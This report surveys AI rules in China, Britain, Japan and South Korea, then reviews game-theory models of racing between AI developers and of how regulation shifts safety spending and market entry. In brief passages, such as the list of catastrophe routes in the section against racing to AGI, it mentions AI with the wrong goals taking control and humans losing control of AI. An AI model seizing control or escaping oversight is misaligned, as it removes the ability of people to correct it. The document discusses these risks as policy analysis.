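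Public comments closed on 15 November, and the government still has to issue a final list. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reported that companies already have to register some transfers in advance, as of 16 October. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) cited a trade lawyer who thought registration could also affect cross-border investments and intellectual property deals. A start-up with foreign investors might therefore face paperwork even if it never sells a model abroad.

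The commerce ministry said one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. The controls might keep a dangerous technology from some foreign buyers, but they don't require anyone to test a model or make it safer.

### Britain's voluntary testing

British regulators apply existing laws to AI. The Information Commissioner can fine a developer up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for misusing personal data. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine online services up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking online safety law. These maximum fines are larger than the EU's for developers of general-purpose models, but neither regulator has a general power over a model that could help someone build a weapon.

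The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the government body that studies such dangers. It tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. Developers take part voluntarily, as they do in CAISI's tests in the United States, and the institute cannot demand access to a model or block its release.

In July 2024 the UK government said it would seek to put legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it never introduced a bill. Jin Gwang-seong (2026), in *AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英*, reported in December 2026 that the government had ruled out a separate AI law because it feared losing access to the most advanced models. The fear is plausible, since a developer gives up less by leaving Britain than by leaving the whole EU. Competition between countries for access to AI can therefore weaken regulation even if no developer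 lobbies against it.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead wants an international agreement. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, he proposed four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
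- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham hopes to turn these guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The second and third guardrails resemble existing duties in the EU and Illinois. If G20 members made them binding, they would come much closer to a common rule for frontier developers than any national law does. Burnham did not say whether the compact would be binding.

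The first guardrail may be impossible to meet with current science. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's warning that today's safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Lawmakers could require developers to keep control of their models, but could not specify a method for doing so.

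In the United Kingdom, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered developers independent evaluations by the institute. The Budget added £500 million to test frontier models, fund AI-powered cyber defences, and protect schools, hospitals and councils. A separate cybersecurity bill would cover data centres, but not the AI models they run, and would require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

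### Japan's AI Promotion Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act

Japan and South Korea both passed laws meant to help their AI industries grow, but only South Korea's imposes detailed duties on companies. Japan's AI Promotion Act set up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful uses of AI and offer guidance. Ignoring the guidance does not violate the Act, although a company may be liable under privacy, copyright or criminal law. The Act therefore does little to help careful developers compete with careless ones.

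South Korea's AI Basic Act covers three kinds of system, including generative AI and "high-impact" AI. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. High-impact AI is used where mistakes could seriously harm people. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the law, lists areas such as energy, drinking water, health care, hiring, lending, transport and school assessment. High-impact systems need a risk management plan, human oversight and safeguards for users.

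The third group is the closest to frontier models. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, lists three criteria for this group: training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, state-of-the-art technology, and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life.

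This group may be empty. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the law took effect in January 2026, the government believed no model in the world met the criteria. Epoch AI had found three models above 10²⁶ FLOP by May. Either officials doubted estimates of this kind or they thought the models failed one of the other criteria. In both cases, crossing the compute threshold is not enough to bring a developer under the Korean rules, although it is enough in California.

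It is also unclear which systems are high-impact. Jie reported the government's view that no Korean service qualified yet, because the category was for fully automated systems. The lawyer Lee Geun-woo takes a broader view in Jeong Jong-o's *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), warning that software for ranking job applicants might qualify even if a manager makes the final decision, since the manager may simply copy the ranking. Companies must check whether a system is high-impact before releasing it and should keep a record of their reasoning. They can ask the ministry to decide, but Lee advised them to allow for a long wait in their launch plans.

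Cho Byeo-ri (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'*, counted 461 online enquiries to the government's help desk by September. Of these, 212 were about transparency duties and 117 about whether a system was high-impact. Small companies are less able than large ones to pay lawyers to answer such questions, so they may have to delay a product or guess what the law requires.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than Anthropic's average revenue every ten seconds in the third quarter of 2026. Jie reported that the ministry would fine a company only after the company had ignored an order to correct the problem. The duties already apply, but the ministry has put off most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as a death.

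This grace period ends in January 2027. *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”* (Kim Si-so, 2026) reports that the Korea Enterprises Federation asked the government on 8 December 2026 to extend it because some detailed standards were still missing. Employers have an interest in delay, but small companies do seem unprepared. In a survey of 101 start-ups presented in January 2026, only 2% said they had a compliance plan and were working on it, though more may have prepared since.

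The law may soon change. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counted nine bills to amend it between late June and early August. One would let the government designate and supervise models that threaten national security or public safety, which could extend the law to models that don't meet its present criteria. Another would drop the labelling duty for simple edits such as colour correction.

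### Foreign developers and newcomers

China is the hardest of the four markets for a foreign developer to enter. Under the Interim Measures, the regulator can have a foreign service blocked for breaking the rules, and a foreign company would have to make its model meet Chinese political standards. Chinese developers must meet the same standards, but they would build for that market anyway. The rules therefore protect them from some foreign competition at home, while their open-weight models compete freely abroad.

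In China, the requirements for entering the market depend on what a company wants to build. A company with its own model has to prepare the tests, check its training data and wait for official approval. This costs little compared with training a frontier model, but the delay can hurt the company if a rival already has permission. A start-up that uses an approved model through a programming interface can usually complete a simpler registration with local officials, but it then depends on a supplier that may also be a competitor.

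Britain and Japan treat foreign and domestic developers much the same, and neither country has AI-specific requirements for entering the market. Newcomers still have to follow data protection and copyright law.

South Korea's law applies to foreign companies that serve Korean users. According to the International Trade Administration, those without a local office must appoint a representative in the country if they meet any one of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or a million daily users in Korea. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argued that oversight should depend on a system's risk and not on its owner's size or nationality. A representative does give officials someone to contact at a foreign company, and they can already reach Korean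 companies at a local address. But the AI revenue threshold is low enough to cover quite small companies.

The hypothetical developer from the comparison of EU and US law trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and had revenue of $200 million. If it were an American company, it could launch in Britain and Japan without AI-specific paperwork. In South Korea it would fall below the compute threshold, but it would have to label its output and, if at least $6.6 million of its revenue came from AI, appoint a representative. In China it would need official acceptance before releasing the model to the public.

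## Economic models of a race between AI developers

None of the laws in these six jurisdictions limits how fast a developer can improve its AI models. Economists have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out how fast developers would go without a limit. In these economic models, a company that sincerely wants safety may still hurry, because going slowly would make it fall behind without protecting it from a rival's mistake. In most of the models, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation that can be bad for everyone in it even though nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

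### Cutting safety to win

Much of this work goes back to a paper from Oxford University. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

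A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning, 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, two things change:

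- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ.
- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now riskier by ε. The probability of that is 1/n, so the team loses ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

s = µ/(en), or complete safety if this comes to more than 1

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, which gives a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams each choose 1/5, which gives an 80% risk. Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own low safety, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same. Less enmity lowers the risk. At e = 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, although five teams still face a 60% risk.

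Knowing more about skill increases the risk. In the first two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own skill, and it is also 67% if both teams learn each other's skill as well. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams reduce the risk in one case, when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, their formula gives a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams take safety risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

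These results concern what teams know about their rivals' abilities, so they are not an argument against laws that make developers publish their safety practices. The teams also choose only once and can't react to each other, so they can't agree to slow down.

### The number of developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

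When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet. Dziuda explained in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm might as well try to win, because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part.

An invented example shows the logic. A catastrophe would cost each of two firms $100 billion, and winning would earn $60 billion. A firm that developed AGI alone would have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. Two firms racing would cut corners, raising the risk to 50%, and each would have an even chance of winning if they avoided catastrophe. The table gives one firm's expected result:

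| | Rival stays out | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays out | 0 | −$40 billion |
| Firm races | −$4 billion | −$35 billion |

If its rival races, a firm loses less by racing too. But neither firm would want to race alone, so both could also stay out. Each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

A believable promise can change those expectations. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a firm that commits to going slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too. Firms may also want a law that binds all of them, since it would relieve the pressure to keep up. A developer may therefore call for regulation to ease that pressure, rather than out of public spirit or to shut out smaller rivals.

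More money or computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. The risk falls when there are few firms, because they can do more safety work while also developing faster, but rises when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with only a few developers.

An earlier paper by one of these economists, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), found instead that the danger is greatest with two competitors and that adding more makes them less reckless. His formula gives this result whenever a firm would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain from winning. His model differs from Armstrong's in whose carelessness matters. In Armstrong's model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a team in a crowded race can cut safety and probably never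 face the consequences. In Polborn's, every firm ends up with a product, and the least careful one determines the risk for all. A firm that becomes the most reckless therefore always raises the danger to itself, while its chance of beating many competitors barely improves.

Regulation that drives developers out of the market would usually make the race safer on Armstrong's assumptions, but on Polborn's it could make the race less safe by leaving only two rivals.

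### Restraint without government

In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without government intervention.

The firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady speed, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger until the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. After that there is a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, which may grow as the AI gets further ahead.

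Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the smaller rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on the size of the hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Their profits grow fast enough to make up for the danger, so both do better by racing than by staying level with safety research.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or stay level with safety research. Both would prefer to stay level, but neither wants to slow down if the other won't.
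- Above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. A leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps going.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at 90% of top speed instead, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant hazard of 0.3 would produce a race in the first case and restraint in the second. Faster safety research encourages restraint because a firm gives up less growth by slowing to match it.

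The firms count only their own lost profits, so they may race at a level of danger that the public would reject. Their restraint also depends on the threat that if one firm speeds up, the other will race from then on. This threat works only if the other firm finds out in time. Developers often have better models in-house than the ones they have released, and the longer they wait to release them, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track internal models. California's reports on internal models go to the state, so by themselves they would do little to reassure a rival.

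Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model a race in which a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at or before a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms detect a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, and they certainly will if each thinks the other is probably a fanatic that would never stop. Faster detection does not always help, because with a moderate level of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

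### Racing compared with a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule could slow a race. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical companies each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable, with 5% going to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower company reaches each level of capability better prepared.

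The companies hurry for two reasons. First, they are competing for a commercial prize worth half of what the industry stands to gain at the end. A company a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. Second, a catastrophe at any company ruins all three, but each counts only its own loss, so the harm to the other two is an externality.

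Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a company will accept it. For a racing company the hurdle is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ measures how much a month's head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The hurdle is the smallest cut in the hazard that would make a company accept a month's delay. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, it is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If the companies decided together, it would be 0.25%, because delaying everyone equally doesn't change who wins. A racing company would therefore refuse a month's delay that cut the hazard by 5%, although the group would accept it.

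The table gives Gan's main results:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
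| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an assumption, and the other rows are results. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing companies would spend 50% on research.

The contest seems to matter more than the shared hazard in this version of the model. Removing the contest alone lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points (91%) that a common rule would achieve. But the two forces multiply each other, so the contest's share of the reduction depends on which force is removed first. If the companies already counted all the danger they created, removing the contest would account for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%.

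### Why halving research adds only four months

Gan's arrival-time formula shows how long the takeoff period, T, lasts if a company spends a share x of its computing power on capability research:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here x₀ is the full-speed share of 50%, and T₀ is the full-speed time of 18 months. The exponent ε is 0.5, so quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace. Research capacity grows at rate γ, doubling every 12 months, so e^(γT) equals 2^(T/12).

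Suppose a company halves its research share to 25%:

1. At full speed, 2^(18/12) is 2.828. Subtracting 1 leaves 1.828.
2. The ratio of the shares is 50/25 = 2, and 2^0.5 is 1.414.
3. The right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828 = 3.586.
4. T is 12 × log₂(3.586) = 22.1 months.

Halving research delays the end by only about four months, from 18 to 22.1 months, because the pace falls by less than half and the company's computing power keeps growing in the meantime.

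To stretch the period to 69 months, the companies would have to cut research to 0.06% of their computing power, which would at first almost halt research. But computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after 69 months they would have about 2,900 times as much, and 0.06% of that would be more than all the computing power they started with.

### Unilateral restraint, open source and the Accord

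If one company cut its research to 0.06% on its own, Gan calculates that its two rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. If the prize were smaller relative to the companies' other value, the rivals would respond to slight restraint by speeding up. Gan is therefore less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one careful company can achieve. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, since each would gain by breaking it.

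The White House Accord includes voluntary safety controls and outside audits but does not limit speed. Each company still gains as much by hurrying as it would without the Accord, so the Accord does not slow the race in Gan's model. Its audits could still reduce the risk if they led to more safety work. If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, although the companies would offset part of the benefit by raising research's share to 75%. This would reduce the risk more than one company's restraint would. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4%.

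Gan also found that open source could slow the companies as much as a common rule. If each company immediately published every discovery about capabilities, none could get ahead, which would end the contest. They would also share one frontier, so each would bear the full danger that its own research added.

Real open-source releases differ greatly from what Gan models. They come late, which gives the publisher a head start. Companies also keep some research private, and releasing a model's weights doesn't necessarily reveal how the developer made it. Foreign rivals can use whatever companies publish. Gan also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so the calculation leaves out people who would use published discoveries to do deliberate harm.

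### Do the assumptions hold?

The models' results depend heavily on how much the winner gains. In Gan's model, halving the value of a head start lowers the racing companies' risk from 75% to 49%. A RAND report on early leads in AGI describes one view that rivals will invest, imitate and catch up, as they have with earlier technologies, and an opposing view that AGI could let a leader stay ahead permanently. The present market looks more like the first view, since the followers are close enough to force the leaders to cut prices, but this may change if AI starts to improve itself much faster.

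Companies could also promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong's model. The promise can make the race safer without leaving the companies worse off, as long as no company has a clear lead. Companies would have to commit early, because one that expected to win would have less reason to sign.

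Most of the models assume that a company gains speed by giving up safety, but a company can also gain by waiting. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that competition may make firms release AI too early, to get ahead, or too late, to learn from a rival's experience. Early release is more likely when the firms use similar technology. The companies in Gan's model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so they lose no revenue by diverting computing power from them. With four or five companies, customers get none. A real developer needs sales to pay for its chips, which probably limits how much computing power it can divert.

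Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a catastrophe that would ruin everyone makes no difference to a company deciding whether to release AGI before its rival. If the rival will release an equally dangerous system anyway, the company faces the same expected loss whether it waits or not, so its decision depends only on the prize for releasing first. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that a high enough risk stops firms from racing. They assume that a rival may respond to a slowdown, so restraint can make a company safer.

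Tan proposes prize-sharing and liability for the harm done to everyone in the race as remedies. He acknowledges that nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but argues that liability would still deter companies because they can't know beforehand whether a failure would be total or small enough to end in court.

The harm from many AI accidents would not be shared in this way. If criminals used one company's model to attack a hospital, the hospital would suffer most and the company's competitors might gain customers. Rivals have no common interest in preventing such harm, so the arguments for mutual restraint don't apply.

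Gan's figures also depend on the chosen inputs. Gan set the strength of the contest to produce a fast race, so the model can't be used to judge whether real companies are racing that fast. When Gan lowered the full-speed risk from 75% to 25%, a common rule still reduced it to about 4%, but the benefit shrank from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest's average contribution fell from 65% to 44%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the companies choose a speed of 50%, because they would go faster than that even without a prize for speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, but these don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they probably understate the comparable risk.

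Changing the length of the takeoff period makes less difference. If it lasted 36 months at full speed, a shared rule would stretch it to 84 months and reduce the risk to 4%. The general finding that companies go faster when racing than when acting together is therefore much more reliable than the figure of 69 months.

The common rule in the model may not be the best one for society, because Gan's calculation maximises only the companies' joint payoff. It leaves out the benefits that patients, customers and scientists would lose by waiting, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

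### The argument against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. It focuses mainly on countries, especially the United States and China.

People who favour racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, each side scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing gives a higher score whatever the other side does, so both race and score 2 instead of 3.

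Their first objection is that racing is more dangerous than these scores suggest. They list five largely separate ways in which AGI could lead to catastrophe:

- AI with the wrong goals takes control.
- Someone who controls obedient AI uses it to dominate others.
- A country goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI first.
- A series of smaller disruptions causes society to break down.
- People gradually hand over so much power to AI that they can't take it back.

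Making AI do what its developers intend would eliminate only one of the dangers. If there were five dangers, each with an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 23%. Eliminating one would lower this only to 19%.

A race also makes safety research less useful. A test can reveal that a model is dangerous, but this helps only if the developer is willing to stop. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Supporters of racing reply that slowing down would delay safety research too, because researchers need advanced models to study. This is partly true, but treaties, laws and public debate also take time, and better models may not speed them up much.

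Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would gain lasting control. A small lead might not be enough, and rivals could steal the model or sabotage the data centres. Military power would still depend on making large numbers of weapons, which could take years.

Lowering the score for a race between both sides from 2 to 1, to reflect the extra danger, doesn't change the best choice, because 1 is still better than the 0 that a side gets by holding back alone. If racing alone were worth less than the 3 that each side gets when both hold back, each would hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same. If a race between both sides were worth less than 0, holding back would be better even against a rival that raced. Doubts about the value of winning are a reason to lower the score for racing alone, and a high risk of extinction is a reason to lower the score for a race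 between both sides. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lets readers try this with their own estimates of the risk.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely more on each side's ability to influence the other. Racing makes a rival more likely to race, while agreements and deterrence can make the rival less likely to. They are unsure whether a side should race if it is certain that its rival will.

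This argument is weaker in some ways for companies. A company would bear only a small part of the harm from a war or a social breakdown, and falling behind could bankrupt it. But a company has even less chance than a country of gaining permanent control, since its employees can leave and its government can regulate it. The pressure to keep up may come more from financial obligations than from the hope of total victory. If Anthropic slowed down on its own, for example, it would still have to meet its spending commitments.

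## Economic models of how regulation changes safety spending and entry

Most AI accidents do limited damage. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, and cost the agency some money and goodwill. The agency therefore has a reason to pay for safety even if no law requires it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much such companies would spend on safety and how regulation would change that amount.

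### A provider and the firms that build on its model

In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do, which benefits every firm.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much more safety training to do for its own product.
4. The firms compete for customers.

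The firms pay for accidents, and the provider does not. A firm's cost per unit of output is:

c = a + b/K^β

K is the total amount of safety data behind the firm's product, b is the cost of accidents when K is 1, β measures how quickly more data reduces that cost, and a covers everything else. The provider's data counts for less than the firm's own because it is less relevant to the firm's task.

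Let A measure how much profit a firm loses when its unit cost rises, and let λ be the price of a unit of safety data. The firm then tops up its safety data to a target:

K* = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Suppose β is 1, bA is $400,000 and λ is $4,000. The target is √100, or 10 units of data. If the firm bought all the data itself, it would spend $40,000 on data and lose $40,000 to accidents, for a total of $80,000. With either 5 or 20 units, the total would be $100,000. If the provider's training is worth 6 units to the firm, the firm buys only the other 4.

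Competition raises the amount of safety data each firm aims for, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. With four firms and moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), half of what a firm gains by cutting its costs comes at the other firms' expense. Each firm then aims for 41% more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit.

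That is too much only from the shareholders' point of view. The same four firms would still aim about 6% below the level that maximises combined profits and consumer benefits. Even that calculation leaves out any harm to consumers that the firms don't pay for.

Adding firms has a different effect from making their products more similar. With more firms, each sells less and has less to lose from accidents, so it sets a lower safety target. In this example, going from two firms to four lowers each firm's target by about an eighth. But the provider does more as the number of firms grows, because one round of training benefits them all, and with enough firms this raises total safety.

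But the provider still tends to do too little. Suppose $3 million of extra training would save each of four firms $1 million. If the provider and the firms have equal bargaining power, the provider recovers only half of the $4 million in savings through higher fees. It would lose $1 million by doing the training, although the group would gain $1 million. The firms would be better off paying the provider more to do the training, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has chosen how much to do.

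Tsoy also considers competition among several providers, which lowers fees but leaves safety spending unchanged as long as firms find it costly to switch providers. This result is more reassuring than those of the race models, mainly because Tsoy's model has no prize for developing AI first.

### Minimum standards, audits and fines

The table continues the example, with a provider whose training is worth 6 units and firms that each aim for 10. The last column shows a firm's data spending plus its accident losses, including any fines, but excludes access fees.

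| Rule | Provider's units | Units each firm adds | Total | Cost to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 10 | $56,000 |
| Firms' products must reach 8 units | 6 | 4 | 10 | $56,000 |
| Firms' products must reach 15 units | 6 | 9 | 15 | $63,000 |
| Provider must supply 9 units | 9 | 1 | 10 | $44,000 |
| Provider must supply 15 units | 15 | 0 | 15 | $27,000 |
| Fines make accidents four times as costly | 6 | 14 | 20 | $136,000 |

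A standard below the firms' own target has no effect. Auditing the provider to make sure it supplies 9 units doesn't make the products safer either, because each firm cuts its own spending to match. The audits can still save the industry money, since the provider does the work once for everyone.

Fines work in this example, but they are expensive for the firms. The cost of an accident must quadruple for firms to double their safety data, which halves the number of accidents.

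A very strict rule can drive companies away from AI. If products had to reach 40 units, each firm would buy 34 of them and its costs would rise to $146,000. A firm that saved less than this by using the model would stop using it. A provider could also leave the market if its fees no longer covered the training that the law required.

Making the provider liable for accidents may achieve little. If the law only shifts part of the existing cost from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety stays the same. New liability increases safety spending if training can prevent the accidents. Otherwise, it mostly shrinks the business, which gives the companies less reason to invest.

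Tsoy assumes that officials can measure safety and enforce the rules perfectly, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The results therefore apply better to a faulty customer-service chatbot than to a model that could help someone build a weapon.

### When a weak rule backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a minimum standard can also make AI less safe. In the simplest version of their model, a provider does some safety work, and a specialist then adapts the AI for a particular use. Customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

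Suppose revenue equals total safety and the two companies split that revenue equally. Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5, because any more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.45:

1. Before the rule, a provider that did no safety work would have left the product at 0.25, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25. The provider would have earned 0.125, less than the 0.1875 it earned by doing its part.
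2. Under the rule, the specialist has to reach 0.45 even if the provider does nothing. The provider can therefore do nothing and collect half of 0.45, or 0.225.
3. The specialist pays 0.45², or 0.2025, to comply and keeps only 0.0225. This is still better than leaving the market and earning nothing.

| | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Provider earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
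| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Product must reach 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and product must reach 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a standard that applies only to the specialist lowers safety if it is set between 0.375 and 0.5, has no effect if it is weaker, and raises safety if it is stronger. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with cost curves of this shape, some standard will lower safety however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

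The last row shows that rules for both companies can double safety and leave both better off. Without the law, the provider could not rely on the specialist's informal promise to add 0.5, because once the provider had added its own 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25.

The backfire disappears in Tsoy's model because the firms make up any shortfall between what the provider does and their own target, with or without a rule. A standard below that target therefore gives the provider no new reason to cut back. This result follows from assuming that every unit of safety data costs the same and that each extra unit does less good than the one before. Laufer and colleagues instead assume that each improvement costs more than the last but is worth just as much.

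Real companies may fall between these assumptions. A start-up that can access a model only through a programming interface might find large safety improvements very expensive, which is closer to Laufer's assumption. The risk that regulation backfires is greatest where the law regulates uses of AI but not the underlying models. South Korea is closer to this than the EU because the South Korean category for the most powerful models may not contain any.

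### Safety requirements and entry

Safety requirements can make it easier to enter the market if they fall mainly on established companies. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) compare an established company with a newcomer that faces less scrutiny from regulators and the public. Making a model safer partly conflicts with making it perform better, so the established company has to give up more performance, and the newcomer can match it with less training data.

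This is true even if the established company has unlimited data, because its safety requirement still holds back its performance. With a smaller dataset, the newcomer's advantage depends on how much data the established company has. Using an estimate of how language models improve with data, Jagadeesan and colleagues identify three stages for a newcomer with no safety requirement:

- At first, the newcomer needs about as much data as the established company.
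- Later, when the established company doubles its data, the newcomer needs only about 68% more.
- Eventually, extra data for the established company hardly raises the amount the newcomer needs.

The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly as the two companies' safety requirements converge. Halving the gap between the requirements multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight at first, and by about fifteen once the gap is smaller.

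Laws that exempt small developers, such as the three US state laws with a $500 million revenue threshold, preserve some of this advantage, while a uniform standard would remove it. But the newcomer enters the market by being less safe. The model also leaves out the cost of chips and legal compliance. It assumes that safety reduces performance, whereas in Tsoy's model extra safety data never makes a product less useful, so a newcomer would not have this advantage.

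### Why a large company might want regulation

A uniform requirement can help large companies by raising their rivals' costs. Suppose every developer must pay $5 million for an audit. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $50 million. If the small company closes, half its sales move to the large one, and the large one makes a 40% profit on them, it gains $10 million from a law that cost it $5 million, even if the audits never find a problem.

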